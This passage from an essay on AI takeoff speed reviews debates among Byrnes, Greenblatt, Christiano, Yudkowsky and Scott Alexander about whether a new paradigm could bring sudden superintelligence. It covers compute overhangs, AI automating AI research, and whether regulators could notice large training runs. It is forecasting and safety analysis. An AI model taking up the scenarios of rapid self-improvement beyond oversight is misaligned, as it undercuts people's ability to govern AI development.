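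In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes uses the history of language models as further evidence. He contrasts two schools of thought. The first holds that machine learning researchers quickly come close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, at least until the paradigm changes. Byrnes loosely associates this view with Christiano, who guessed in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and software tools of 2017, could nearly match the state of the art in three years, or just 60 person-years. The second expects a long series of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together cut the compute needed by orders of magnitude.

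Byrnes's estimate that core learning methods improved less than tenfold after the Transformer fits the first school better. If a new paradigm approached its limits as quickly, little time would separate its first impressive result from its best one. He calls the estimate "a big 'if'" and the comparison weak evidence. Oddly, he and Christiano can share the premise and still expect opposite kinds of takeoff. Byrnes, unlike Christiano, makes an exception for paradigm shifts that are hard to discover.

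A low ceiling on software improvements can also be a reason to expect a slower takeoff. A commenter on the same post argued that if pure software improvements soon run out, even AI systems that improve their own software will have to wait for more compute to progress. Both conclusions can be right, because the commenter was thinking of present methods, while Byrnes was thinking of new ones.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, by contrast, estimates that progress in AI software is probably outpacing growth in the research effort it requires. AI that automates the research could then speed up progress despite diminishing returns, and takeoff could be fast with present methods, without any missing insight. But the estimate depends on the measured rate of software progress. If much of that progress came from running a few old inventions at larger scale,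 as Gundlach's experiments suggest, the feedback would be weaker.

### Greenblatt's objections

In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt doubted that a simple algorithm would be quick to develop. He wrote that much of how a modern LLM works would fit in a 30-page guide, but that it took years of research to work out. He also expected people to use early versions of the new method together with LLMs, and to run them on big clusters long before anyone made them efficient. He predicted that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone would train a less efficient system on far more hardware and use it to automate large parts of AI research.

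Byrnes had challenged believers in a gradual takeoff to name a bottleneck that would let the new method do impressive work but keep it below superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. Greenblatt named efficiency. To match top experts, an early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and he thought closing that gap would take a while. At the commenter's price, a run of that size costs about $200 million, so only large organisations could afford it and regulators could probably see it.

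They also disagreed about how to read the history of Go. Byrnes compared the next paradigm to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to far surpass it. Greenblatt estimated from DeepMind's results that each tenfold increase in training compute had improved the program's play by two to four standard deviations of human ability. Going from a skilled player to strongly superhuman play would then take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For more general AI at the level of the best people, he expected only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same improvement would take about 40,000 times as much compute. A large company already has enough chips for that increase if the new method starts on one gaming GPU, but the improvement will take years if the first useful version already needs a whole data centre.

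Another commenter argued that evolution can keep a change only if it is useful by itself, so the brain's algorithm probably combines many separate innovations, perhaps 20. By this argument, a machine with half of them should be a weaker or more expensive AI rather than a useless one. Byrnes replied that such a machine would still be worse than an LLM, so it wouldn't count as impressive. A third commenter pointed out that a steam engine copied piece by piece may not work until the last piece is in place.

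Greenblatt's case seems stronger on the use of existing tools. Byrnes thinks adding imitation would hinder a brain-like system, much as a student who automatically repeated every sentence would learn less than one who asked what it meant. But developers wouldn't have to use human writing that way, and they would have strong commercial reasons to find some use for it.

Byrnes's forecast is hard to test in advance because he predicts that the crucial research will look unimportant until shortly before the end. One testable part, that LLMs would remain research aids like search engines and programming tools, has done badly, since OpenAI's agents already finish many research tasks on their own. He also wrote that LLMs would never found a company and build it into a billion-dollar business without human help, and so far none has.

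### Christiano's conditions for a fast takeoff

In his 2021 argument with Gwern about recurrent networks, Christiano described how a change like the one from LSTMs to Transformers could produce a fast takeoff. Suppose the old methods stop improving at 10²⁵ FLOP, but researchers are already working with 10³⁰ FLOP, and the new method is worth more than a factor of ten. A great deal of nearly useless compute would then become useful at once. He thought the Transformer was a poor example because, even if LSTMs did stall, they stalled near the scale people were already working at, so there was little unused compute for a better design to use.

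Christiano also considered a case in which AGI research uses only a small share of the world's compute, so that a modest improvement could set off a very rapid increase in spending. He thought this unlikely when AGI is close, because companies would already have done most of the feasible scaling.

He expected jumps to shrink as the field grew. In a separate debate with Yudkowsky that year, he called the Transformer a smaller win than AlexNet and said that within a few years a clever innovation worth even four times the compute would greatly surprise him. He granted that the Transformer's gains in translation counted against his view, and he put the chance of a fast takeoff at around 30%. Reasoning models may also count against it, since Epoch AI put their gain at about a factor of ten. But his prediction was about innovations that take little work compared with the rest of the field, and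 OpenAI put a lot of work into o1.

The gap in Tyre's first condition would take more than eight years to open if compute budgets grew fourfold a year from 10²⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP. Companies are unlikely to keep quadrupling their spending for that long on a method that has stopped improving. In his second case, though, LLMs could keep getting better at programming and mathematics, which would justify bigger budgets, without ever gaining the missing ability. All the compute bought for them would then be available when someone found that ability.

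In his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano also gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would come before world output was growing at a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky thought that order of events would better fit his own view that AI can become very capable before it changes the economy much. Researchers proved the hypothesis with AI in November 2026, and the world economy is growing far more slowly than 7% a year. But Yudkowsky himself gave only a 40% to 65% chance of a proof before the end of the world, so the result favours his view by about two to one at most.

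### The Transformer's first three years

The Transformer changed the field gradually. The 2017 paper was about translation and parsing, the first GPT came a year later, and GPT-3 came in 2020. Training compute rose about 14,000-fold between the big Transformer of 2017 and GPT-3, and researchers could study several weaker models in between. If the next breakthrough of that size spread as slowly, governments would have years to respond.

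Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doubts that it would. He thinks most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and "we've already scaled up". If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. In 2017 nobody had a cluster ready for a run as large as Llama 3's, but several companies could repeat that run today on machines they already have.

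But hardware explains only part of the delay. OpenAI trained the first GPT in a month on eight GPUs, the same number that Google had used for the big Transformer, so lack of money can't explain why that step took a year. Researchers first had to discover that the design was good for more than translation. Later they had to learn how to divide a compute budget between model size and data, which they got wrong for two years, and how to turn a text predictor into an assistant. A new paradigm would bring its own puzzles, but many more researchers would be working on them, with AI agents to help.

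Reasoning models are probably a better guide to the speed of adoption now, because OpenAI already had the money, the chips and a strong base model when it built the prototype. It still took ten months to release o1, which suggests a delay of months rather than days or years. But this is only one case, and reasoning was added to existing models rather than replacing them.

A replacement for LLMs might have to wait until they stop improving with scale, because Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that leading laboratories won't risk a new paradigm before then. If that happens, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try proposals they already have, after which progress resumes from where it left off at the same rate. His forecast is gradual even though it includes a missing breakthrough, because he assumes the new method would take over the work LLMs were already doing.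 In Tyre's sudden case, the new method could also do something LLMs never could.
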